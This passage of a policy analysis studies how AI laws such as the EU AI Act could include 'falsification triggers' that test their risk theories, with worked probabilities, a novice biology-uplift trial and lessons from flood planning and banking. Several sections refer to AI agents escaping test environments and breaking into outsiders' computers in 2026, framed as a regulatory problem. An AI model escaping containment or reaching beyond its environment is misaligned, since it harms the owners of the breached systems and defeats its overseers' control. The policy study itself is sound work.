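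Finally, a test can greatly reduce the estimated risk without showing that it is small enough to ignore. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, with chances of 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The overall chance is their product, 1%. If an experiment shows that the first step has only a 5% chance, the overall chance falls to 0.1%. No experiment on novices can settle whether a 0.1% chance of a million deaths justifies a law, because that also depends on what the law costs and how much of the risk it removes.

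Legislators can still use triggers to test narrower claims, such as that compute identifies the dangerous models or that danger begins at release. They could attach a trigger to each of these without attaching one to the belief that some AI model might one day cause a catastrophe. If the compute trigger fired, officials would have to find another way to identify dangerous models, but they wouldn't have to conclude that there were none.

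## Setting a trigger's level: false alarms, missed failures and delay

A trigger can raise a false alarm, firing when the risk theory behind a law is sound, and officials then give up rules that were working. It can also miss a failure, not firing when the theory is wrong, so that officials go on supervising the wrong models. Legislators can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. If the compute trigger fired whenever the best threshold removed less than 70% of the errors, instead of less than 50%, it would catch more failures but raise more false alarms.

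How much harm a false alarm or a missed failure does depends on the law. Suppose a law requires companies to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. If officials wrongly abandon the theory behind the law, thousands of people could die in an attack, whereas keeping a failed theory would mostly waste companies' money and inconvenience some biologists. Legislators should therefore require strong evidence before this trigger fires.

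For the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, however, a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm. If officials wrongly conclude that unreleased models endanger outsiders, companies do some unnecessary safety work, but if they wrongly keep the exemption, agents may go on breaking into other people's computers. One or two cases could therefore reasonably be enough to fire the exemption's trigger.

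In general, officials should give up a theory when

P(theory is wrong) × cost of a missed failure > P(theory is sound) × cost of a false alarm

### How much a firing should change officials' minds

Suppose officials are 80% confident in a theory. Its trigger fires with probability 0.7 if the theory is wrong and 0.1 if it is sound. Out of 100 laws in this position, 80 have a sound theory, and the trigger fires for 8 of them. The other 20 have a wrong theory, and the trigger fires for 14. The theory is therefore sound in 8 of the 22 cases in which the trigger fires. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

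P(sound | fires) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36%

If the trigger doesn't fire, confidence rises to 72/78, or about 92%.

Legislators who treat this trigger as a refutation will be wrong more than a third of the times it fires. That may be acceptable, because when it fires the odds are 14 to 8 that the theory is wrong. Giving up the theory then makes sense unless a false alarm does more than 1.75 times as much harm as a missed failure. For the law on biological weapons, a false alarm might do a hundred times as much harm as a missed failure, so a single firing wouldn't be nearly enough to justify giving up the theory.

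A second trigger helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Legislators can require both to fire, or let either one count:

| Rule | Fires if the theory is wrong | Fires if the theory is sound | Confidence after it fires | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 70% | 10% | 36% | 92% |
| Both of two triggers | 49% | 1% | 8% | 89% |
| At least one of two | 91% | 19% | 46% | 97% |

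Requiring both triggers makes false alarms rare, but officials would then miss about half of the real failures. Repeating one test also reduces false alarms, but it delays detection. If the compute trigger needs two bad yearly tests in a row, and results in different years are independent, officials can expect a false alarm about once in 110 years instead of once in 10. They would also need an average of 3.5 yearly tests, instead of 1.4, to recognise a failed theory.

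Triggers that share a data source are not independent. If two triggers both rely on the compute figures that developers report, an error in those figures may set off both. If a first false alarm raises the chance of a second from 10% to 60%, and a first correct alarm raises the chance of a second from 70% to 80%, two firings leave confidence at 30%, compared with 8% if the triggers were independent. If the triggers always fire together, the second adds no information and confidence stays at 36%, where the first firing left it.

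The compute trigger and its added condition on later training have this weakness because both use developers' compute records and the same tests of dangerous tasks. Officials would learn more by adding evidence from other sources, such as police reports on which models criminals use.

### What a clean record proves

Inspectors can find no failures in a sample even when the true failure rate is several percent. Suppose they check 60 randomly chosen tests of AI agents and find that no agent left its test environment. If the true escape rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the inspectors can therefore rule out only escape rates above about 4.9%.

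Dividing three by the number of checks gives a quick approximation. To rule out an escape rate above 1%, inspectors would need about 300 clean checks, and to rule out one above 0.1%, about 3,000. A company with 100 escapes in 10,000 such tests a year would still have about a 55% chance of passing the 60 checks.

The calculation assumes that inspectors notice every escape. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to nearly 10%. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, so inspectors may learn little more from 60 checks of the same model in the same test environment than from one check.

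### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers have run an experiment much like the one imagined earlier, in which novices try to grow something harmless with or without AI. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, they ran it because OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether this ability would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

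*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters companies normally use. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

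The main question was how many participants would complete three tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| All three | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

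Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks, so the difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five of the study's tasks, using a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

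### What the trial could refute

The trial had too few successes to reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the much lower success rate they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% of participants to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

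These figures can be used to calculate how much the result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose an official is 80% confident that AI doubles a novice's odds, and thinks the only alternative is that it makes no difference. The trial had a 64% chance of a non-significant result if AI doubles the odds, and about a 95% chance if it makes no difference. A non-significant result should therefore lower the official's confidence only to about 73%. If the official were instead 80% confident that AI triples the odds, it should fall to about 53%. Fewer people finished with AI than without it, and using the actual counts lowers these figures to roughly 63% and 39%.

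A law that treated "no significant benefit" as a refutation would therefore reward small trials, because a company's models would be more likely to pass if it recruited fewer people. Legislators could instead set the trigger by the size of the benefit they care about. For instance, the theory would count as refuted for a given model if the whole 95% interval for the odds ratio lay below 1.5, and as supported if the whole interval lay above 1. Under this rule, the trial by Hong and colleagues would count as undecided. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would need about 440 people in each group.

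To choose 1.5 or some other figure, officials need to know how much a given benefit would add to the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat found a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. A fivefold benefit lies well outside the trial's intervals, so the trial is fairly good evidence against the most alarming claims about mid-2025 models, but it can't exclude a smaller benefit that might still matter.

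The original study is much weaker evidence about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials for assembling DNA, and that most then failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and that 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had given bad advice on a step that requires no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

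Other evidence from the same period also suggests that the models helped more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tasks. A trigger based on computer tasks would have strongly supported the theory, while one based on laboratory work would have left it undecided.

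The theory that AI helps novices make biological weapons also involves steps that neither study covered. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the harmless virus they chose is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. So even a large benefit from AI in the trial wouldn't have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

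A failure to finish the trial's whole workflow isn't fully reassuring either. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, an attacker might not need to do anything as difficult as that workflow.

The trial could therefore refute a specific, dated prediction, such as "by mid-2025, AI will make novices five times as likely to complete this work", but not the general theory. Someone would have to run it again to test 2026 models. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released newer models.

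### How long a real change takes to show

Climate planners have studied this kind of delay in more detail. The Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and water shortages, adjusts its plan as the climate changes, and a group of ten experts watches for signs that the next step is due. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the programme chose which signs to watch for.

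The researchers simulated weather records for a future with 4°C of warming by 2100, then checked when a statistical test would detect the change. They used the common 5% standard, under which a stable climate would produce such an extreme result one time in 20. In half of the simulated records, the summer shortage of rain became detectable between about 2025 and 2035. The change in average summer river flow took until about 2035 to 2045. The change in sea level was detectable sooner, on average at some point between 2018 and 2035. Because these dates are simulated, they show how slowly a real trend can emerge from natural variation, not when anyone detected it.

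Indicators close to the cause of a change usually respond first. A trend is easier to see in the sea itself than in flood damage, which also depends on where people build and how well they maintain the dikes. Averages reveal a trend sooner than extremes, because very high floods are too rare to reveal one in time. The programme counts alarms at its storm barriers as well as closures because alarms happen more often.

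Haasnoot and colleagues note that damage may convince decision-makers more easily than the fast indicators do, because it relates directly to their responsibilities. They recommend watching several indicators and correcting for any overlap, so that officials don't count the same evidence twice.

AI regulators could apply much of this. To test the theory that danger begins at release, they could count escape attempts blocked by a company's security system, which would probably reveal a problem sooner than successful escapes. In a laboratory trial, the number of steps each novice completes is a faster indicator than the number of novices who finish. But averages are riskier for AI, because a model's average ability can rise smoothly while one dangerous ability appears suddenly.

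An indicator for AI can also become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information, and that recent progress was concentrated in the difficult ones. If every model in the AI Office's sample passed a test, the compute trigger couldn't work, because officials would make no errors by calling every model dangerous. S, the share of errors that the threshold removes, would then be undefined.

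The delay also has to be shorter than the time officials have left to act. Haasnoot and colleagues start from the date when a policy will stop working and subtract the time needed to prepare a replacement. Some flood defences take 20 to 30 years to put in place, so planners may have to act on weak evidence or before they detect anything.

Suppose compute stopped tracking danger the day after a yearly test. Even if the next two tests both detected the failure, the wrong rule would stay in force for almost three years: two years for the tests, three months for a ruling, and nearly eight months for an amendment as fast as the one in 2026.

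Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading the evidence to save time. A result below the 5% level would be a strong signal, one between 5% and 15% a moderate signal, and one up to 25% a weak signal. Expensive construction would normally need a strong signal, but a weak one could be enough to start research. In the Netherlands, early evidence that the sea might rise faster than expected led to more research but did not change the plan. Similarly, the AI Office could start looking for alternatives to compute after the first bad test.

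The AI Office could also run such simulations before legislators set the trigger's level. It could generate artificial sets of models, some in which compute separates dangerous models from the rest and some in which it doesn't, and count how often the trigger is wrong. This would replace invented figures such as 0.7 and 0.1 with estimates, though these would be only as reliable as the assumptions behind the artificial models.

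### A warning system modelled on banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a warning system for the models that AI companies use internally. The system follows Basel III, the international banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. Similarly, AI companies with riskier models would have to do more testing and accept tighter controls.

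In the first layer, company staff, outside testers and government evaluators report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to a specialist group, such as one for cyberattacks, that has agreed in advance how to respond. The coordinator also looks for problems that affect several companies at once. For example, if the same trick defeated the safeguards of two companies' models within one reporting period, that would count as a warning for the whole industry.

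The second layer sets the required precautions from three measures. The most important estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies a model's effective training compute (C) by its autonomy (A) and its reach (R), each of the last two scored from 0 to 1. A model with 10^26 FLOP, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 would score 10^25. The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and those with fuller access. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Controls on companies would tighten gradually as the scores got worse, and immediately if a model crossed a declared danger level in a test.

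None of this has been tried. Mehta reports no experiments, describes the weights for testers' access as illustrative placeholders, and leaves validation to future exercises in which officials would respond to simulated incidents. The two US agencies that would run the system have no power to require the reports. The banking rules are in use, but Mehta acknowledges that their record doesn't carry over easily. Auditors can check a bank's accounts against its loans, but nobody can audit "autonomy" in the same way. Central banks can also lend to a failing bank, but no equivalent rescue exists once a dangerous model has spread.

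Gaming is another problem. Banks have lowered their official risk figures by choosing favourable assumptions, so regulators now limit how far a bank's own figure can fall below one calculated by a standard method. Mehta proposes a similar standard calculation for ECAR, along with outside audits.

The proposal would give regulators information they now lack, especially about problems shared between companies. But if three companies reported a dangerous ability in the same month, the cause could be a real surge in what models can do or a fault in a test that all three had used. The coordinator would therefore need to check whether the companies had relied on the same test.

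The system's triggers are meant to tighten safeguards as danger grows, but none of them would show that ECAR measures the wrong thing. The 2026 escapes suggest that it might, because a model inside a test environment has almost no reach, so its score would be close to zero until it escaped. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum reach for very capable models, but doesn't say how high the minimum should be. An easy first test would be to calculate ECAR for the escaped models as they were the day before they escaped, and see whether they scored higher than models that didn't escape.

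## What happens when a trigger fires

Legislators who write a trigger also have to decide what happens when it fires. The rule can change automatically, or the law can require officials to act or publish their reasons for not acting. The law can also require the legislature to vote, or let the rule expire under a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it.

| Consequence | Speed | Who approves the result | Easiest abuse |
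|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic change | Immediate | The legislature, in advance | Manipulating the measured quantity |
| Duty to act or give reasons | Weeks for an answer, months for a new rule | Officials, subject to any veto | Giving the same weak reasons every time |
| Legislative vote | Months | The legislature | Putting off the vote |
| Expiry | Immediate, on the set date | Nobody | Blocking renewal to win a concession |

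### Automatic changes, duties and votes

An automatic change can correct a wrong number but can hardly correct a wrong theory, because legislators would have to write the replacement before they knew what had gone wrong. At most, they could name a fallback, such as a capability test that replaces a compute threshold if the threshold proves unreliable.

Even an automatic change to a number lasts only if legislators accept the result. In 1997 the US Congress adopted a formula that cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, whenever spending grew faster than a target. The first cut took effect in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws to postpone later cuts. These accumulated, and by the time Congress abolished the formula in 2015, the next cut would have been about 21%. An automatic compute threshold would probably survive longer if it moved in small, frequent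 steps.

A duty to act works best when it is clear whether it applies. The EU's user threshold for large online platforms, for example, equals about 10% of its population. If the population changes by 5%, a statistic no platform can influence, the Commission must adopt a delegated act that brings the threshold back to 10%. The AI Act's duty to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" gives the Commission far more discretion over whether to act.

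Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, national authorities can ask the AI Office to act on an AI system that only the Office supervises. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Legislators could easily copy this duty for a trigger, giving the Commission four months after a ruling to propose a correction or publicly defend the old rule.

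Legislators can ignore a duty to vote. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, each chamber of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each national emergency, but Congress held no such vote until 2019. It helps if the law sets a default that takes effect when legislators do nothing. Under a 1990 US law on closing military bases, an independent commission drew up a list of closures. Once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, so members couldn't save only the base in their own district. All four lists took effect. EU delegated acts work in much the same way.

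### Rules that expire

Legislators often renew a rule that has a sunset clause without looking at it again, though supporters of these clauses hope the threat of expiry will make them do so. National emergencies in the United States lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, and Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. Repeated renewal suggests that an expiry date alone won't produce a serious review, though it doesn't prove that a rule was unnecessary.

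Rules also lapse when almost everyone wants to keep them. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists. One senator blocked a quick vote, the programme expired, and federal inspectors lost their power to enforce its rules. On 30 September 2025, a law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed as the government shut down. Congress restored it about six weeks later.

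Expiry would be especially risky for the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Renewing them would take a new law, and four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population could block it in the Council without persuading anyone that the theory behind the duties was wrong. An expiry date suits emergency measures better, because if such a measure lapses by accident, the ordinary rules still apply.

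### The condition that the EU considered and dropped

The EU came close to adopting a condition-based rule in 2026. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. To comply, companies wanted harmonised standards, technical documents that turn legal requirements into practical steps. The standards were late, and many of the national authorities meant to supervise the duties were not ready on time either.

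Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. If no confirmation came, the duties would start anyway on a backstop date.

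| | Uses on the high-risk list | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The condition could only have brought the duties forward from the backstop dates. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 August 2026 that everything was ready, the duties would have started ten months earlier for listed uses and a year earlier for products. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for listed uses.

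By February 2026, the Council's draft had replaced the condition with the two backstop dates. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records governments' reactions, some of them preliminary. Germany agreed that standards were indispensable and thought the Commission's idea went in the right direction, but feared it would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. If the condition stayed, Germany wanted clear criteria for "adequate" and a stronger role for member states or the AI Board in judging whether those criteria were met. Estonia and Ireland wanted fixed dates for legal certainty.

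Denmark also welcomed fixed dates, but pointed out that the Commission had missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the Commission's proposal, the Commission would therefore have judged whether support was adequate while being responsible for some of the missing support.

The Parliament reached the same conclusion as the Council. Its two lead committees chose fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, and approved their position by 101 votes to 9. The European Parliament reported that the full Parliament did the same on 26 March, for the same reason, by 569 votes to 45. In the final vote, 423 members voted in favour, 57 voted against and 174 abstained.

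Companies disagreed about tying the start of the duties to the standards. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that SME United, which represents small businesses, considered the link necessary. Telecommunications companies wanted a full year between the standards and the duties. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates. Small companies may well depend more on ready-made standards than larger ones, which can pay lawyers to interpret the law without them.

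Fixed dates are also risky, because the standards may be late again. In Recital 40 of the final law, legislators wrote that the Commission should have the support measures in place in time, but recitals aren't binding, and the duties will start even if the measures aren't ready. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, either companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to amend the Act again.

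The episode is only indirect evidence about falsification triggers, since the condition was whether paperwork was ready, and nobody had to admit that a theory of risk was wrong. Still, a trigger with a numerical threshold and an outside judge would answer Germany's objections better than the Commission's proposal did. Estonia and Ireland's objection is harder to meet, because any condition leaves companies unsure what will happen. Legislators could at least let companies know when the rule might change, by setting the dates of tests and rulings in advance and guaranteeing a year's notice before any new duty.

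### How companies and officials can game a trigger

Companies can avoid a rule by releasing products before it applies. Under Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, a company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. It could therefore sell one unit on 1 December 2027 and thousands afterwards. Spain warned that older systems would escape effective oversight, and proposed that all of them comply by August 2030. Legislators could also exempt only the units sold before the duties start, or set a cutoff date that has already passed when they announce the rule.

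Companies also stay just below thresholds. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of French firms with 49. If a threshold were set at 10^25 FLOP, a developer could plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^24. Officials could make this less attractive by increasing duties gradually with compute, so that models just below and just above the line had almost the same duties.

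Selective disclosure can make a test misleading even if every published result is true. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of appearing safe in any one test. If the company runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, the chance that this result is reassuring is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. To prevent this, officials can require companies to register each test before running it and report every result. Officials also need to run some unannounced tests of their own. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

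Officials who control what happens after a trigger fires can use that power to protect a rule or one another. Under the EU's budget rules, a government deficit above 3% of national income is supposed to start a procedure that can end in a fine. When France and Germany broke the limit, the decision fell to the member states' finance ministers, who suspended the procedure against both countries in November 2003. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004, but the governments loosened the rules a year later. By 2025 the EU had not fined any country for its deficit, though it had fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because a regional government had misreported its spending. It may therefore be easier to punish false data than to enforce the consequence of a trigger, so an AI law should have a separate penalty for false data.

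Drawing the judges by lot makes it harder to choose a friendly panel. Suppose 20 of the Scientific Panel's 60 experts want to keep the compute threshold whatever the evidence. An official who picks five judges by hand can take all five from those 20. If the five are drawn at random, experts from that group will form a majority about 20% of the time. Drawing more judges would lower the risk further, but some rulings need specialists, and there may be few to draw from.

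Deadlines limit a different abuse, in which officials put off acting. The Commission's 2025 proposal had this advantage, because its backstop dates would have ended the delay however long the Commission took to judge the standards adequate.

### Should loosening a rule need more evidence than tightening it?

The main argument for a higher hurdle for loosening rules is that some harm can't be undone. If officials free a developer from its safety duties and the developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, restoring the duties later won't recall the copies. Companies also have money to produce evidence for looser rules, while the people a model might harm usually don't know they are at risk.

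As with a trigger's level, how sure officials need to be before acting depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly dropping a rule does nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, officials should drop it only when they are more than 90% sure it is unnecessary. By the same reasoning, they should introduce the rule if there is more than a 10% chance that it is needed.

Opponents worry that rules will pile up if it is hard to correct a rule that is too strict but easy to correct one that is too loose. Companies would then spend money on duties that protect nobody, and regulators would spend time enforcing them. People who would have benefited from a product that was never built don't lobby for looser rules.

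Requiring more evidence to exempt models than to cover them is also difficult when officials replace one proxy with another. Replacing a compute threshold with a capability test might exempt a large, harmless model and cover a small, dangerous one. If the exemption required more evidence, the law would cover both models, and each correction would widen its scope.

The EU asked for less evidence in some ways when it loosened its AI rules in 2026 than when it wrote them. The Commission prepared an impact assessment for the original AI Act, but not for the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. It described the changes as technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Yet within three months, governments were comparing the conditional start with fixed dates. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment when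 it has a choice between policy options.

The Commission published a staff analysis and estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It also had little time before the duties began. But according to Pingen, the EU's data protection authorities warned that postponement could affect the protection of fundamental rights.

A higher hurdle makes sense for permanent changes to rules against severe, irreversible harm. Officials could loosen other rules in stages. For example, if the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, developers of the newly exempt models could continue to report serious incidents for a year. Reporting would take them little effort and would show whether the Commission had exempted the wrong models.

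### From signal to legal change

The time from the first signal to a corrected law depends on what is wrong. The table adds up the time each step takes for a wrong compute threshold, which the Commission can change by delegated act, and for a failed theory, which needs a new law. It assumes that officials review the threshold twice a year and that a falsification trigger fires after two bad yearly tests, though neither arrangement exists yet.

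| Step | Wrong number | Wrong theory |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and selecting signals | 2–6 months | 2–6 months |
| Waiting for a review, or for two tests | 0–6 months | 12–24 months |
| Ruling on the trigger | None | 3 months |
| Preparing the legal text | 2–4 months | 2–7 months |
| Parliament and Council | 3–6 months | 8 months |
| Total | 7–22 months | 27–48 months |

The figures for a new law come from the 2026 amendment. The Commission opened the first related consultation seven months before making the proposal, and its last call for evidence two months before. Companies would usually also get extra time to comply, and agencies often finish reviews late.

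The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it increases by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 during the three- to six-month objection period alone. Over the whole process of correcting a wrong number, it increases by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 in the fastest case and 13 to 19 in the slowest, so a tenfold increase in the threshold could be out of date before it took effect.

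Testing is the slowest step in the table for a wrong theory. Officials could repeat the test three months after a bad result instead of a year, which would cut the total to between 18 and 39 months. The two tests would then be more likely to share an error, so a different team should run the second one. The Commission could also start drafting a new law after the first bad result and discard the draft if the second test contradicted the first.

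The slowest step may be deciding to begin, which the table leaves out. The Commission has no deadline for this decision, as the unchanged compute threshold illustrates. Requiring it to act or give reasons by a set date could save more time than a faster legislative procedure.

The EU can move quickly when a suitable bill is already open. By February 2026, Spain had proposed banning AI systems that generate sexual images without consent, and the ban took effect about ten months later. But Finland had objected that new prohibitions could delay the rest of the bill, which had to pass before August.

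Officials need interim measures for the months between a trigger firing and the rules changing. The Commission can already designate individual models that the compute threshold misses. To change the threshold more quickly, legislators could add the urgency procedure that some other EU laws contain. A delegated act would then apply immediately, and the Commission would have to repeal it if the Parliament or the Council objected. The procedure would be safest if it could only lower the threshold, because raising it for even a few weeks could free a developer to publish a model that nobody can recall.

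Companies that suddenly come under a rule may need time to learn how to comply. During the 2026 negotiations, Austria suggested starting the high-risk duties on time but delaying the penalties. Authorities could then have given guidance and demanded corrections before they could fine anyone. The same approach could shorten the notice period after a trigger fires.

Neither designation nor a lower threshold would help much if the trigger for the research and testing exemption fired, because the exemption would still be in force. Legislators could prepare for this by writing a standby duty into the Act that would take effect once the judges had ruled that unreleased models were reaching outsiders. Developers would then have to report how they contained such models and let the AI Office inspect their test environments. The duty could expire after two years, about enough time to pass a new law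 if the Commission started work immediately.
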